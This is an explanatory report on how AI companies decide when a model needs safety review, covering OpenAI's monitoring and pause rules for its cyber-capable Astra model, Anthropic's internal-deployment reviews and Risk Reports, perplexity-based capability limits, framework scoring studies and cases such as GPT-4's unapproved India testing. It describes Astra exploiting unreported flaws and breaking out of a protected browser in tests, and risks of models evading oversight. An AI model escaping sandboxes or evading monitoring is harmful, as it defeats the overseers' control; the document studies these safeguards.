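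If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The research team therefore can't keep a run going just by arguing that the evidence is unclear. Under the Preparedness Framework, by contrast, a doubtful case reaches the SAG only if someone raises it.

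Even if everyone meets these targets, a run could continue for an hour after the system detects a problem (30 minutes for the alert and 30 for the decision). Stopping the run takes little of that time. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report from November, OpenAI can now halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of a stop instruction. The company could shorten the rest by letting the monitoring system pause runs without waiting for staff. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI suggested this in its September guidelines on safety cases, though those guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. An automatic pause limits the damage when the alert is real, but each false alarm interrupts an expensive run.

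OpenAI estimates that monitoring inference (running a model to produce output) adds roughly 20 percent to the compute that inference uses, though the increase varies a great deal between jobs. This is probably one reason to have a capability cut-off. Researchers run many experiments on weak models, and monitoring all of them would use computing power that could go to the dangerous ones.

### How Astra came under stricter rules

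OpenAI made a broader rule for Astra after its tests in early August. As OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains, several days of internal evaluations and expert assessments had led the company to conclude that it could not rule out a Critical level of ability. A model is Critical for cyberattacks if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected real-world systems, and develop working ways to exploit them, without human help.
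- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

From August 7, OpenAI required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, whatever the purpose. This rule would apply, for example, if a researcher had Astra write and run code to produce data for another experiment. The general rule would not, because that is neither reinforcement learning nor an evaluation. OpenAI also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing work on one of its own models because of cyber risks.

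OpenAI acted when it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical capability threshold, and confirmed that it had only 25 days later, on September 1. If the company had waited for confirmation, Astra could have spent those weeks under the ordinary rules.

An automated score alone would have been a poor basis for the decision. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, and a perfect score can't show how far a model's ability exceeds the test. OpenAI also worried that material from the test had got into the training data, so it built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the host computer.

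The framework requires safeguards during development, but this helps only if someone tests the model at that stage. OpenAI tested Astra during development. If it had tested only shortly before release, most of the training would have been over by the time it learned that the model needed protection during training.

After pausing work, OpenAI used its new security requirements to decide what could resume. Staff reviewed the paused jobs one by one, prioritizing safety and alignment research. The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested the safeguards on smaller runs. It restarted the large run on August 28, four days before announcing that Astra was Critical, but kept some smaller experiments on hold. Restarting the large run depended on the safety and security of the training environment, so OpenAI did not have to wait for a final determination of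 Astra's abilities.

### Reviews between stages

By November, OpenAI had extended monitoring to all internal deployments of frontier models that use tools, and to most other internal and external deployments. It had also begun to require the safety review between stages.

A model can get much more access when it moves from research to internal deployment. During research, OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes, which are closed computing environments with no live internet connection. Once a model is deployed internally, employees can let it use the internet and the company's Slack messages, code and internal systems. A review before internal deployment takes place while OpenAI can still contain the model, and long before any release.

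It can be hard to tell when a model leaves research, though. OpenAI defines internal deployment as employees using models for practical work, but the research stage also includes some use of models inside sandboxes. For example, a researcher might have a sandboxed model write a training script, then copy the script out and use it to train the next model. Because the model itself stays in the sandbox, a company could reasonably count this as research, in which case no review between stages would be due.

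Access can also grow after a model has passed its review. An internal model might be able to read code in March, change it in April, and control the servers that train its successor by May. OpenAI evaluates whether its protections suit a model's access at each stage, but none of these changes moves the model to a new stage. A company could close this gap by listing the permissions that require another review. The list would be a fixed trigger and fairly easy to check against access records.

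OpenAI's November account says that determinations for a model used only internally "may be reviewed" with the SAG. This optional review fits poorly with the Preparedness Framework's rule on internal agents, which would bring some agents to the SAG before staff use them. OpenAI did hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, but withholding a model from release does not guarantee that the SAG reviewed its earlier use by staff.

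### Anthropic's review before internal deployment

Anthropic became more concerned about internal use when it assessed Claude Mythos Preview earlier in 2026. In its report, Anthropic considered the danger from a misaligned model with powerful access inside an organisation. It rated the overall risk very low but higher than for previous models, and concluded that it would have to work faster on safeguards to keep the risk low.

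Anthropic now has a process for reviewing models before internal deployment, which its *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers in the chapter on misalignment. The timing matters because the Responsible Scaling Policy's own rule on significantly more capable internal models has a 30-day deadline, and a model can write a lot of code in that time. A review before staff start using the model can prevent harm that a later analysis could only detect.

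The August report also shows why a company should count unreleased models. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an explanation of the report on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's most capable model on July 15 was "Model 2", which only its own staff used. Anthropic considered it slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. A report limited to released models would have left it out. Anthropic also claims in the report that external use is less likely than internal use to lead to catastrophic harm from misalignment. If that is correct, a trigger tied to release comes too late for most of this risk.

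*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses Anthropic's argument and was written for METR. The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they gave less credit to the safeguards. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge the company's reasoning but could not compare its list of reviewed models with a list of every model its staff had used, which is how an auditor would look for missed cases.

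Anthropic also plans to record all critical AI development work in central logs and have AI systems search them for security threats, suspicious behavior by people or models, and training that departs from the company's published principles. Anthropic calls this an "eyes on everything" state. Complete logs would let the company find a hazardous project that nobody had sent for review. The company would still need a rule for which findings a person reads. If the searching system is closely related to the model under suspicion, both may have the same flaws.

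This plan belongs to Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. A model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also reached if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. In Anthropic's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, so doubling the speed would fit two years of growth into one and produce 81-fold growth (9 × 9). The policy allows the company to act on an expected doubling as well as an observed one. This matters because by the time anyone could measure 81-fold growth, the model responsible would have been in internal use for months.

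### Internal use in California law and at Google DeepMind

California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain in their published frameworks how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. They must also send summaries of any such assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. The law doesn't require a review before internal use begins, so a developer can assess a model weeks after staff start using it and still comply.

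OpenAI's response to the law is fairly narrow. Its Frontier Governance Framework covers internal use in only some cases, and only for risks from models that circumvent oversight. OpenAI also writes that risk assessment "may take place" throughout a model's life, including during development, so a research team has no set point at which it must ask for one. The company's review between stages goes further, but it is a practice that OpenAI has adopted and could change.

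Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case review before the external launch of a model that has reached a relevant critical capability level. In September 2025, the company extended this requirement to large-scale internal deployments for the levels that concern AI research. The extended rule covers the case that worries Anthropic most, in which a model helps to build its successor. But it applies only once tests have shown that the model has reached the level, and "large-scale" is open to interpretation. Use of a model might spread from ten engineers to a thousand over a few months without anyone deciding to start a large deployment.

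### A waiting period before a model helps build the next

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation that would include "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without people. He wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to develop the next one, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

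The wait would apply to only one kind of internal use, so the company could still test the model or use it for other work. The wait's length is fixed, so an outside inspector could use access logs to check whether the company observed it. The trigger is discretionary, because someone has to decide whether a model is "much" more capable than its predecessor. A company could also avoid the wait by increasing capability in small steps, unless the law compared each model with the last one that had completed a wait.

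Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major releases at roughly 110 days, so a wait of 60 to 90 days would take up 55 to 82 percent of it. Engineers would have to keep using an older model for much of the time, which gives their company a strong reason to decide that the new one is only somewhat better.

A waiting period does not by itself ensure that anyone examines the model. Amodei's other proposals would help, since he also calls for evaluators inside the companies, and for public agencies or licensed third parties that could block training or deployment. Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next frontier models by about six weeks. According to Infocom, a Greek technology site, the company said it decided this independently of any safety incidents, so the delay was closer to a scheduled pause than to a pause triggered by an event.

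### OpenAI's proposed limits and how perplexity works

OpenAI proposed a different trigger, based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 22, 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki suggested that developers agree on limits to capability and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor models reaches a specified milestone. Chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman took up the idea eight days later in *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted developers to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, and the conditions for passing the first limit to focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

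Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token in a text it has not seen before. At each point the model gives every possible token a probability. The tester notes the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next, takes the natural logarithm, averages the results over the whole text and reverses the sign:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Suppose a model gives the correct tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. The log-perplexity is (0.69 + 0.22 + 2.30) / 3, or about 1.07. Perplexity, for which lower is better, is e raised to that power, or about 2.9. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had to choose among 2.9 equally likely tokens.

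OpenAI measures this mainly on its own internal code. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. The fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means that perplexity fell from about 2.7 equally likely choices to 2.1. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be.

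That uncertainty is the main argument for such a trigger. A test of virology skills detects only virology skills, whereas a perplexity limit could stop a training run because the model had become much better in general, before anyone knew which dangerous abilities it had gained. Developers can also measure perplexity during pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text, before any employee has used the model for practical work. And the limit accounts for better training methods without requiring an estimate of the efficiency gain, the part of Anthropic's fourfold rule that two engineers could dispute.

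### Objections to perplexity as a shared measure

Perplexity's most serious weakness is that it does not reflect improvements made after pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem step by step, greatly increases capability without lowering perplexity.

The commentator thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining perplexity score hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Nearly all progress in that period came from later training and reasoning. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's score would not have triggered a review for most of the models from those years. It would also miss a new tool attached to an existing model.

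Scores from different companies are also hard to compare because developers divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a 1,000-byte text into 250 tokens and has a log-perplexity of 0.8, while another splits it into 200 tokens and scores 1.0. Both models predicted the text equally well, because their total loss is 200 (250 × 0.8 and 200 × 1.0), even though the first has a lower score. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggested dividing the total by bytes instead of tokens, which gives both models about 0.29 bits per byte.

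Microsoft could already compare its models directly with OpenAI's, because it uses OpenAI's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and had access to OpenAI's test data. Its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Other outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures because the test data is the company's private code. If OpenAI published the data, they could check the figures, but a developer could also train on the data and get a low score that meant very little. An independent body could avoid both problems by keeping the data secret and running the tests itself.

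It is also unclear where to set a limit. Text is never fully predictable, so log-perplexity has an unknown floor above zero. If the floor were 0.60, a fall from 0.99 to 0.97 would remove 5 percent of the remaining distance to it, and a fall from 0.70 to 0.68 would remove 20 percent. Equal drops in the score could therefore reflect very different gains in ability. Past scores offer limited guidance because people learned which abilities appeared at each level only after building the models.

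Ajeya Cotra of METR nevertheless considers perplexity a natural measure for limits on development, and Amodei welcomed it as a step towards a common measure of capability. But OpenAI's proposal is still too incomplete to work as a trigger. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set no first limit or date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that he did not specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Until developers agree on these details, a model could reach 0.68 without any company having to stop training.

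## Scoring studies, review counts and interviews on company discretion

Most of the companies' written triggers depend on at least one word that the company interprets, such as "significantly" or "plausible". Several groups have tried to measure how much discretion these words give companies. Most score the published documents, because those are what outsiders can get. There is less evidence about what companies do in practice, and it comes mainly from company surveys, counts of reviewed cases and interviews with staff.

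### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, produced the most detailed scoring. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assessed the twelve companies that had published a safety framework after promising to do so at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. It took its criteria from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and banking, and grouped them into four equally weighted parts: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance.

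Each framework received a score of 0 (not mentioned), 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent on each criterion. One researcher scored three of the four parts, another scored the fourth (governance), and two more then checked all 780 scores. A firm promise ("we will") scores higher than a discretionary one ("we may consider").

Anthropic came first with 34 percent and OpenAI second with 33. The median was 18 and the lowest score, Cohere's, was 8. A company that copied the best existing wording on every criterion would get 54 percent. (SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24 percent. The researchers disclose this, but it is a reason to put less weight on that score.)

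The low totals partly reflect the yardstick, since nuclear power and aviation have had decades to develop their practices. The differences between criteria are more informative:

| What the framework should contain | Highest score | Companies at 10 percent or below |
|---|---|---|
| A set interval for testing capabilities | Anthropic, 100% | 7 of 12 |
| A procedure for deciding whether to go ahead | Six companies, 75% | 2 of 12 |
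| Escalation and incident response | NVIDIA, 75% | At least 5 of 12 |
| An executive risk officer | Anthropic, 75% | 8 of 12 |
| Internal audit | Microsoft, 50% | 9 of 12 |
| A process for finding unknown kinds of risk | None above 10% | 12 of 12 |

The frameworks are much clearer about how companies decide about a model than about the screening that prompts the decision. Ten of the twelve companies describe their decision process reasonably well, but seven write almost nothing about how often they test, even though testing is what would trigger a decision.

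Anthropic earned its perfect score on testing intervals for its May 2025 policy, which set a fourfold compute multiple and a six-month limit. The company dropped that rule nine months later. The South Korean company Naver had the next best score, 90 percent. It promises to test every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold.

The bottom row of the table matters because a new kind of danger will not set off any trigger if every trigger refers to a known category, such as biological weapons. OpenAI's 2023 framework included a workstream for adding new categories of risk, but Stelling and colleagues found no company that now has an equivalent commitment.

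Only Anthropic scored above 25 percent on risk officers, for its Responsible Scaling Officer. The researchers couldn't tell whether the Officer is meant to make decisions or to challenge the people who make them. This ambiguity is a problem for screening because the Officer also interprets the triggers. OpenAI got 90 percent for having the SAG as an advisory committee, but only 50 percent for its power to challenge management, since leadership can decide without it.

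Seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero for internal audit. Microsoft scored 50 percent for stating that its framework is covered by the company's ordinary internal audit. It did not make clear whether the auditors examine the AI risks or only check that staff followed the procedure.

### From "will" to "may"

Two of the companies rewrote their frameworks during the study, so the researchers could score both the old and new wording of the same promise.

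Google DeepMind's earlier text promised that a model's safety case "will be updated" through red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and revisions to the company's threat models. In the September 2025 version, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". This change made a trigger for repeat review optional rather than expected. The company's score for monitoring its safeguards fell as a result, but was still 50 percent because its framework refers to such monitoring more explicitly than any other framework.

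The other example is xAI, which committed in February 2025 to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in certain emergencies. By August it had changed this to "may notify", and it lost marks for escalation.

Companies also often promise to develop a safeguard when they need it, without specifying it in advance. Google DeepMind, for instance, writes that it is actively researching approaches to the most advanced level of misalignment risk it describes. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6 percent. The lack of detail is understandable, because nobody knows yet which measures will work. But when a model triggers a review, the reviewers may have to invent the standard while a product team waits to launch.

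The scoring method marks down discretionary wording because outsiders can't check whether the company has kept its word. A low score for such wording therefore indicates poor accountability, but not necessarily that the company catches fewer hazards. A company with a vague rule and cautious staff might send more of its dangerous updates to review than one with an exact rule about the wrong quantity. Stelling and colleagues do not claim that discretionary wording catches fewer hazards. They conclude that the frameworks, as written, suit a company's own learning better than outside scrutiny.

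The law may also encourage companies to use the word "may" in their frameworks. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, and it is hard to show that a company broke a commitment if it said only that it "may" do something.

### Grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than frameworks. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on 37 indicators for nine companies up to June 3, 2026. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew, weighting the indicators as they saw fit.

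Anthropic's C+ was the highest overall grade, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. For safety frameworks alone, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. The panel complained that thresholds are rarely quantitative and that it is often unclear who has the authority to stop a launch. It wants OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group (SAG).

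These grades are only partly independent confirmation of SaferAI's scores. In the frameworks category, the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, but its own panel did the grading. Where the two rankings differ, it is usually because they count different things. SaferAI puts Meta a point above Google DeepMind because Meta's text is more explicit. Google DeepMind is well ahead in the index, which also counts research and testing.

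The panel's sharpest criticism was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had created a lasting replacement.

### What a document can show about practice

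A score based on a company's documents can understate or overstate what the company does. Some companies may do more than they publish. Others break published promises. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a public summary of a model's abilities and tests), although its framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results. A framework can also get full marks for having a threshold, even if that threshold is far too high to catch anything. SaferAI's researchers acknowledge all of this, and the Future of Life Institute likewise has to assume that official company statements are true.

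The institute's survey gives slightly more direct evidence of what the companies do in practice. Five of the nine companies answered. One of these, the Chinese developer Z.ai, has no published framework. Of the other four, one described its framework as fully implemented, two as substantially implemented, and one as still in progress.

The institute asked Google DeepMind whether it had released the same version of its latest flagship model that went through the final round of safety evaluations. The company said it had not, because staff had made "very minor" fine-tuning changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after testing. The summary in the model card did not mention these changes. The company explained that it considered the previous model, 3.0 Pro, its last "new" flagship for the purposes of its framework. But elsewhere in the survey, it cited the 3.1 Pro model card for the tests on its "last release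 of a new model".

The changes may well have been harmless, but the company decided for itself that they were minor and that the model was not new. Scoring the wording of its framework would not have revealed either decision.

OpenAI disclosed that broad internal use of the model began before outside testers had finished their safety tests.

### Anthropic's case for version 3

The debate over company discretion has been most heated about version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026. In earlier versions, Anthropic set capability thresholds in advance, specified safeguards for each, and implied that it would pause if it could not put those safeguards in place. Version 3 replaced much of this with Risk Reports, in which the company argues that the overall risk is acceptable or explains why it is going ahead regardless.

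In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI describe the company's reasoning as a collective action problem. If Anthropic pauses and its competitors don't, less careful companies take the lead, and Anthropic can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Other companies then release the same dangerous models anyway.

The other reason is that the old policy gave Anthropic's employees an incentive to find that a model had not crossed a threshold. They made that judgment themselves, and declaring a threshold crossed could cost the company a great deal of money or even force it to stop. It was easier to find that a threshold had not been reached when the test was hard to interpret, a difficulty Anthropic had run into with Claude Opus 4.6 earlier in the same month.

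An argued case reduces that pressure, because the company can admit that a risk is high without automatically having to stop. Outsiders can also examine the company's reasoning, as METR's reviewers did with the August 2026 report.

Another argument is based on candour. Anthropic's old pause commitment had an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency, but from the second version on, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund thought the company would probably never have paused, and they preferred an honest policy to a strict one that nobody follows.

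### The charge that little now binds the company

The critics' best argument is about timing. A threshold set in advance binds a company because the company commits to it before knowing what it would have to give up to comply. A company writes a Risk Report after it has built the model, when it has already spent the money and has customers waiting. Under version 3, Anthropic could publish a Risk Report, conclude in it that the risk is unacceptably high, release the model anyway, and still comply with its own policy.

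Anthropic's new Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, does not fill the gap, since the company says the goals are not hard commitments. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

The critics can also cite Anthropic's own record as evidence that preset thresholds had worked at least once, at some expense, and had spread. In its account of the old policy, Anthropic writes that its ASL-3 standard, a set of protections against theft and misuse, proved feasible, and that it applied these protections to the relevant models in May 2025. It adds that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own.

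Anthropic must still keep at least the ASL-3 protections once its models reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. It must also publish the Risk Reports on schedule, and a third party checks every year whether it has followed its main procedures. Staff can report violations anonymously. Apart from the ASL-3 protections, these obligations concern procedure and publication, and none of them would stop a launch because the risk was too high. The critics are therefore mostly right about stopping launches, though they are mostly wrong about disclosure.

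Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of the change and became more positive as they studied it. They value the Risk Reports particularly for covering models that only Anthropic's staff use. But they still think that dropping the pause makes the company more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and they point out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They suggest commitments that would have burdened it little, such as requiring the board's approval before deploying any model above a certain capability level. Anthropic has since partly addressed their objection about the lack of outside scrutiny by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an external review.

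They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse. Several have loosened their pledges, but not always because of Anthropic. OpenAI's framework has let it adjust its requirements in response to competitors since April 2025, and Google DeepMind added a similar allowance in September 2025, months before version 3.

Both sides argue mainly about capability thresholds, and Anthropic's reasons are much weaker when applied to review triggers. Crossing the fourfold compute multiple required staff to run a comprehensive assessment but never required anyone to pause. The assessment took some weeks of work and did little harm to Anthropic's competitive position, so there was far less reason to fudge the multiple. Anthropic could have dropped the commitment to pause and kept the multiple as a trigger for review.

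### Microsoft's count of sensitive uses

Microsoft has one of the few review programmes that publishes figures. Its Sensitive Uses programme covers applications of AI, so most of its cases are products and custom systems and not new frontier models. According to Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission, teams must notify the company's Office of Responsible AI of any sensitive use. In Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), a use counts as sensitive if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any of the following:

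- affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, as a system that decides who gets healthcare first would
- cause significant physical or psychological injury
- restrict or undermine human rights, as cameras that identify people at a protest might.

All of these criteria require judgement, such as deciding what is "foreseeable". Teams seem to read them broadly. For example, Microsoft reviewed Copilot Cowork, an assistant that sends emails and manages calendars, because it can act on a user's behalf, though none of the criteria mentions that ability.

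The programme has handled more than 1,900 submissions since 2019. Over 450 of them came between July 2025 and June 2026, nearly twice the earlier average of about 240 a year. More than 30 percent of the recent cases involved agents or similarly autonomous systems, and almost 30 percent were systems built for particular customers.

In the same twelve months, Microsoft ran nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features under a separate process. Employees answer a few factual questions about what they are building, and software then routes them to the relevant requirements. Factual questions are a good idea because an engineer can say much more reliably whether a product remembers earlier conversations than whether it might harm someone. Microsoft has also added quality checks on the process.

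Microsoft reviews all models in some categories without screening them first. *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) states that the company's reviews covered every flagship model added to its Azure OpenAI service and every release of Phi, its family of small models. Anyone with a list of those releases could check that claim.

Nobody can do the same with the 450 sensitive uses, because that figure counts only the projects teams submitted, not all those that met the criteria. Microsoft's teams would have submitted 90 percent of qualifying projects if there were 500, but only 9 percent if there were 5,000. The count may have grown because teams became more conscientious, or because they are building more agents and reporting the same fraction as before.

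### Meta's questionnaire

Meta has gone furthest in automating the screening. In May 2025 the American broadcaster NPR reported, from internal documents, that the company planned to automate up to 90 percent of its risk assessments for new products and features on apps such as Instagram and WhatsApp. Until then, human reviewers had checked most changes for risks such as those to privacy or young people. Under the plan, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision, with a list of requirements to meet before launch.

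Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep human experts for novel or complex issues. But according to the documents, the company was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety. In October 2025, Business Insider reported that Meta was cutting jobs in its risk organisation as automated checks took over more of the work.

The reply is partly right. Most changes to an app are trivial, and a reviewer who reads hundreds of trivial cases will probably read the important one badly. But the reply depends on the questionnaire correctly identifying low-risk cases, which is in doubt. Suppose a company makes 1,000 assessments a year and automates 900. If the software wrongly clears 2 percent of those, 18 hazardous launches go out without review by the experts the company kept for hard cases.

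The answers also come from the team that wants to launch, so this is self-assessment. Unlike people, the software applies the rules consistently, but if a team describes its product too favourably, the software will produce the same wrong result every time.

### Who brings projects to review

Interviews help explain why teams might keep a project to themselves. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin, Smart and Katila, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people who worked on AI ethics in technology companies. These workers mostly had to persuade product teams to take an interest. This was hard because the companies organised their work around launches and rewarded what they could measure, and ethics can seldom be measured. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the personal relationships through which ethics staff heard about projects.

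The same study found that people who raised concerns took considerable personal risks, especially those from marginalised groups. Someone who delays a launch is easy to identify and gets no credit for preventing harm.

Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021). They found that companies commonly acted in response to outside pressure, such as bad press or a regulator's interest, rather than looking for problems in advance. In a 2023 study of what software engineers and others in the industry do about ethical concerns, Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 people and interviewed 21. Company incentives and fear for their jobs often limited how far people could take a concern.

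All three studies used small, self-selected samples and appeared before any frontier developer had published a safety framework, so they can't show how often staff at OpenAI or Anthropic keep quiet today. But all three support the conclusion that reviews which depend on someone coming forward will miss cases for reasons unrelated to how dangerous the project is.

Protection for people who speak up is still uneven. Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic's commitments to protect them at 90 percent and OpenAI's at 25 percent, while eight of the twelve companies got 10 percent or less. The Future of Life Institute found that only Anthropic and OpenAI, of the nine companies it assessed, had published a whistleblowing policy. Its reviewers also thought that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba fell short of their policies.

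### Auditing the cases that screening cleared

A company can estimate how many cases its screening misses by having internal auditors take a random sample of cleared changes and review them as if someone had referred them.

Suppose screening clears 10,000 changes in a year. Auditors pick 300 of them at random, test them properly, and find that 3 were hazardous. At that 1 percent rate, screening missed about 100 hazards among the 10,000. If the ordinary reviews found 200 hazards in the same year, screening caught roughly two thirds of the total (200 out of 300). A count of completed reviews can't provide this estimate because it leaves out the hazards that screening missed.

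This figure is rough because the sample contained only 3 hazards. The 95 percent confidence interval for the number missed runs from about 20 to 290, so the true share caught could be anywhere from 41 to 91 percent. Even if a random sample of n cases contains no hazards, the true rate could, as a rule of thumb, still be as high as 3/n. For 300 cases, that is 1 percent, or 100 missed hazards.

Purely random samples are therefore a poor way to look for rare disasters. Auditors can do better by focusing on the changes they consider riskiest. If 500 of the 10,000 changes gave a model a new tool or wider permissions, auditors could examine all 500 and a random 300 of the rest. Changes that a team screened for itself deserve extra attention, as do questionnaires in which someone altered an answer shortly before launch.

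The sample should come from the company's deployment records and access logs, because a list of completed questionnaires omits any change for which nobody completed one, and those changes may be the worst. Auditors should reach their own view of a case before they learn why screening cleared it, or they will tend to agree with the screening decision.

Testing 300 changes properly takes a lot of work and money. A company could instead run automated tests on the whole sample and reserve expert assessments for changes with odd results, but it would miss some dangers that only experts would notice. It could also enter a few invented hazardous projects into the questionnaire each month and count how many it fails to flag. This takes little work, but it doesn't test whether teams fill in the questionnaire for real projects.

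## Cases at AI companies in which the trigger decided what was reviewed

Outsiders can't run an audit like that, so they learn of missed cases mainly when a journalist, a court witness, a watchdog or the company itself makes one public. Most of the well-documented cases come from OpenAI. In a few, staff launched something without a required review. More often, a review took place, but the reviewers didn't see part of the risk because of a label, a disputed phrase or the limits of a monitoring system.

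### GPT-4 and the joint safety board

Microsoft, which builds products on OpenAI's models, set up a Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI in 2021. Microsoft says the two companies agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model was first released or later used in other products. The board reviewed several models this way, including GPT-4.

GPT-4 reached some users in India before the safety board had approved it. According to a March 2025 article by Keach Hagey in the Wall Street Journal, chief executive Sam Altman told OpenAI's directors at a meeting in the winter of 2022 that the safety board had approved three new features for GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that it had approved only one. After the meeting, an employee asked another director, Tasha McCauley, whether she knew about a safety breach in India, where Microsoft had been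 testing the unreleased model.

When Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to the New York Times in June 2024, Microsoft at first replied that it had not used any OpenAI model in India. It later confirmed that some of the tests had included an early version of GPT-4 and that the safety board had not approved them beforehand. According to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, a TechCrunch report, the India deployment was one of the warning signs that led OpenAI's directors to dismiss Altman for a few days in November 2023.

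The lawsuit in that title went to trial in the spring of 2026. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal team had cleared another new model to skip the safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*). When a lawyer asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said no. Hagey had earlier identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo and reported that Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who did not know where Altman had got that impression.

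Altman told the court that he disagreed with testimony depicting him as dishonest, as Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further than Murati and contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo with no safety review. According to Piedmont Exedra, a Californian news site, Molo put this to an expert witness as an assumption, so it is not evidence that the review never happened. The jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, as KTVU's *Live updates* recorded. Those claims concerned OpenAI's founding purpose, so the verdict doesn't settle what happened with the safety board.

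A clearer trigger would probably have changed little, because nobody in these accounts argued that GPT-4 was too weak to need a review. Staff could launch it without one, and a senior manager's word could be accepted as an exemption until a colleague checked it. A company can set its launch software to block any model that has no recorded approval, much as OpenAI now requires a link to an approved safety case for some research jobs. It can also require exemptions to be in writing. In the Indian case, the block would have had to cover Microsoft's servers too.

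### "Not frontier" and "experimental"

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers on April 14, 2025, without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model would not get one because it was not a frontier model.

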